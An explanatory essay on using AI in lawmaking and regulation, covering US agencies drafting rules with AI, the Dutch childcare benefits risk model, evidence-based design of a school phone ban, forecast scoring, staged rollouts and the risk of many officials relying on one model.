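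ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Transportation Department planned to write rules with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Gemini then produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, one employee recalled, lacked the regulatory text. The department's general counsel wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and told colleagues, "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

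Other American agencies use AI earlier in the process. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyzes public comments with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A member of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency created SweetREX, a tool for finding rules to repeal. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such uses of AI, notes that the housing department has not said whether it ever deployed the tool.

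American courts can overturn an agency's rule if the agency cannot show that it reached the rule through reasoning. Showing this may be difficult if the agency used a purchased AI model. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the contract rules for commercial products are a poor way to force a vendor to disclose its training data or audit logs.

Consult, an AI tool tested in Britain, groups responses to public consultations by theme, which people used to do. In a 2025 trial on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, it found nearly the same themes as officials did. This is good evidence that Consult can summarize what people wrote, but not that it could predict how a policy would turn out.

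A person is supposed to check the output of all these systems. That takes time and expertise, but the Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department sees the same problem there.

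### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that a human check can provide little protection. Parents in the Netherlands receive an advance toward the cost of childcare and settle the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose which applications its staff should examine. The model was trained on correct and incorrect past applications, and it gave each new one a risk score from 0 to 1. Its inputs included the family's income and, for several years, whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

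The highest-scoring applications went to an official. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that the official got no explanation of the score. Parents then had to prove they were entitled to the money. If they had not paid, or could not document, a small part of their share of the bill, the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused payment plans to many parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

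A model trained this way mostly detects honest mistakes, which are much more common than fraud. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent and another 150 contain honest mistakes. A model that found every incorrect application, and no others, would flag 170 families. It would score perfectly on holdout data, yet 88% of the families it flagged would be honest.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using citizenship in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Also in 2020, a parliamentary committee found in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, because lawmakers had wanted strict rules and judges had upheld the harsh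 repayments for years.

The model was only part of the problem. In many of the worst cases, investigators who suspected a childminding agency of fraud treated all its clients as suspects, assuming that about 80% of them were guilty. Scrapping the model would not have corrected this human judgment. Checking a random sample of applications might have, because checking only suspects can't show whether they break the rules more often than other applicants.

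### Advice on one bill: a ban on phones in schools

Decisions about a new law are made in several stages, and AI is more useful at some than at others. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to ban phones in schools for the whole day.

An AI system can find the evidence on phone bans in minutes. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) studied bans in 91 English schools and found that test scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations, and by 0.14 among the weakest pupils. A similar study in Sweden found no effect. In a randomized trial with nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges, collecting phones before class raised grades by about 0.09 standard deviations. The legislators still have to decide how far results from Indian college students apply to 12-year-olds in their own state. Someone on their staff should also read the main studies, because a fluent summary can leave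 out their most important weakness.

The system can then combine these results into a forecast, such as a gain of 0.05 SD. Across economists' studies, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were typically off by 0.12 SD. If this system's errors were as large and followed a bell curve, there would be about a one-in-three chance that the ban lowered scores. A forecast that starts from studies of phone bans should be more accurate, since the average effects in those studies all lie between roughly zero and 0.1 SD. The legislators have to decide whether a gain that small is worth the trouble. It might be, because a ban costs little compared with smaller classes.

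An average effect can conceal harm to some groups. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a phone ban in a large Florida school district, especially among Black students, and that test scores improved in the second. An AI system can find such results and suggest others whom a ban might harm, such as diabetic pupils who monitor their blood sugar by phone or teenagers who care for a sick parent. It is much less reliable at estimating how much each group would lose. Legislators should ask these pupils and their parents, and then decide which of them to exempt.

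The legislators may disagree about the purpose of the bill. Some want higher test scores, and a ban during lessons might be enough for that. Others want less bullying or more conversation at lunch, which would require a ban during breaks too. Some parents mainly want to be able to reach their children. AI can summarize what residents want and show which version of the bill suits which goal, but the legislators have to choose among the goals and defend their choice to voters.

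Current AI systems save the most time in drafting, but drafting also hides policy choices. A bill on phones in schools has to settle whether a smartwatch is a phone, whether the school day includes the bus ride home, and whether a teacher may search a bag. A model will fill these gaps with something plausible unless somebody asks about them. The model can also help find the gaps. Staff could have it apply the draft to a hundred invented cases, several times each. If its answers to the same case conflict, the wording is probably ambiguous.

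After a year, an AI system could compare attendance, suspensions and test scores with the forecast in an afternoon. But in Florida, a review after one year would have shown the rise in suspensions and missed most of the improvement in test scores. The legislators therefore need to decide before the vote when they will judge each outcome and what result would make them repeal the ban. Otherwise, supporters and opponents can each pick the date and measure that suit them.

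### Recording forecasts before the vote

People can judge how good an adviser is only if the advice was written down. A legislature could require a forecast for each major bill before the vote, with named outcomes, dates and probabilities, and have an independent office score the forecast later.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of American bills, already publishes reviews of its own accuracy. In 2010 it expected about 21 million people to buy health insurance through the new public exchanges in 2016, but only about 10 million did. One reason was that more people than expected kept insurance through their employers. The office can use these reviews to improve its methods, and legislators can use them to judge how far to trust the next estimate.

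But a record takes a long time to build. Suppose one forecaster is closer to the truth than another on 60% of laws. Over 100 laws, it would be closer on about 60, though luck would typically shift that number by about five either way. A legislature that passes ten laws a year with measurable effects would need a decade to be fairly sure which forecaster was better, and by then the AI model would be out of date. Legislatures could shorten the wait by pooling their results.

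Registered forecasts can also distort laws. A minister whose forecast will be scored has a reason to choose easy targets, or to favor test scores over friendships because test scores are easier to measure. Scoring also costs money, since somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the law. It makes sense to start with laws whose effects are large and measurable, and to have someone other than the sponsoring minister choose which outcomes are scored.

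### Staged introduction

The phone ban would be easy to introduce in stages, with a lottery to decide which schools start first. Suppose a school's average score changes by about 0.1 SD from year to year for other reasons. With 200 schools starting now and 200 waiting, luck would typically shift the difference between the two groups by

0.1 × √(2/200) = 0.01 SD

so an effect of 0.05 SD would be clearly visible. With 20 schools in each group, luck would shift the difference by about 0.03 SD, and the state could easily miss the effect.

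The main argument against staging is that, if the ban works, half of the schools will go without it for a year or two. That delay is worth accepting to learn whether to keep a ban that might otherwise last for decades, but it would be far too long for a rule on contaminated baby food. Parents may also object that a lottery treats their children as test subjects. But few states could introduce a complicated program everywhere at once and do it well, so some schools often have to wait anyway.

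Some laws can't be introduced in one place at a time because people would go elsewhere to avoid them. If one county raised its fuel tax, drivers could fill up in the next one, and comparing the two counties' fuel sales would exaggerate how much the tax reduced driving.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This puts the burden of proof on the law's supporters and gives them a reason to collect evidence before that date.

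A law's expiry date should come after its evaluation, with enough time left to debate the findings. In 2021 the US Congress increased the tax credit for families with children for one year only, and the payments ended that December. The Census Bureau published the official poverty figures for that year nine months later, in September 2022. Child poverty, by a measure that counts such benefits, had fallen to 5.2%, the lowest on record. It rose to 12.4% in 2022. The end of other pandemic aid contributed to the rise.

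Even then, legislators may let a good law expire because they are deadlocked over something else, or renew a bad one because they are too busy to read the evidence. Expiry dates also discourage people from planning ahead, which can make a program look less effective than it would be if permanent. For a law that people need to rely on, a fixed date for a public vote on the evaluation may be better than automatic expiry.

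### Publishing the uncertainty

A legislature that hears only that a ban will raise scores by 0.05 standard deviations can't tell whether that figure is a solid estimate or a guess. It should also get a range with a probability, such as an 80% chance that the effect will be between zero and 0.1 standard deviations.

Officials often fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in a series of experiments, including one on the BBC's news website. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while vague words about uncertainty lowered it more.

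A better objection is that opponents of a bill will quote the worst end of the range and supporters will quote the best. Forecasters can also protect themselves by giving a range so wide that no result could prove them wrong. A score that rewards narrow ranges, like the one in the VIEWS contest, discourages this, but only if someone scores the forecasts against the results.

### When many officials ask the same model

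In 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI tools, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. If officials everywhere do this, they will get much the same opinion, with the same mistakes.

Suppose 50 states each forecast the effect of a phone ban, with a typical error of 0.12 SD. The typical error of their average is

0.12 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/50)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the states work independently, ρ is zero and the error of the average is only 0.017 SD, because most mistakes cancel out. If they all rely on the same model and ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.11 SD, barely better than a single forecast. Fifty states that agree would look like strong evidence, although they had really consulted one source.

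Buying language models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Even without AI, legislators don't always work independently. An investigation by USA Today and other news organizations (2019) found that American state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills in eight years that were almost entirely copied from model texts, many of them written by companies and lobby groups. Using a shared AI model might be better than copying these texts. One AI model is also easier to correct than 50 separate offices, as long as somebody notices the mistake. If one model is clearly the most accurate, a state that uses a worse one for the sake of variety will make more mistakes.

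When states share a model, they can also lose the evidence needed to catch its errors. If every state follows the same advice and bans phones in schools in the same year, no state without a ban is left for comparison. Choosing by lottery which schools in each state ban phones that year would still allow a comparison.
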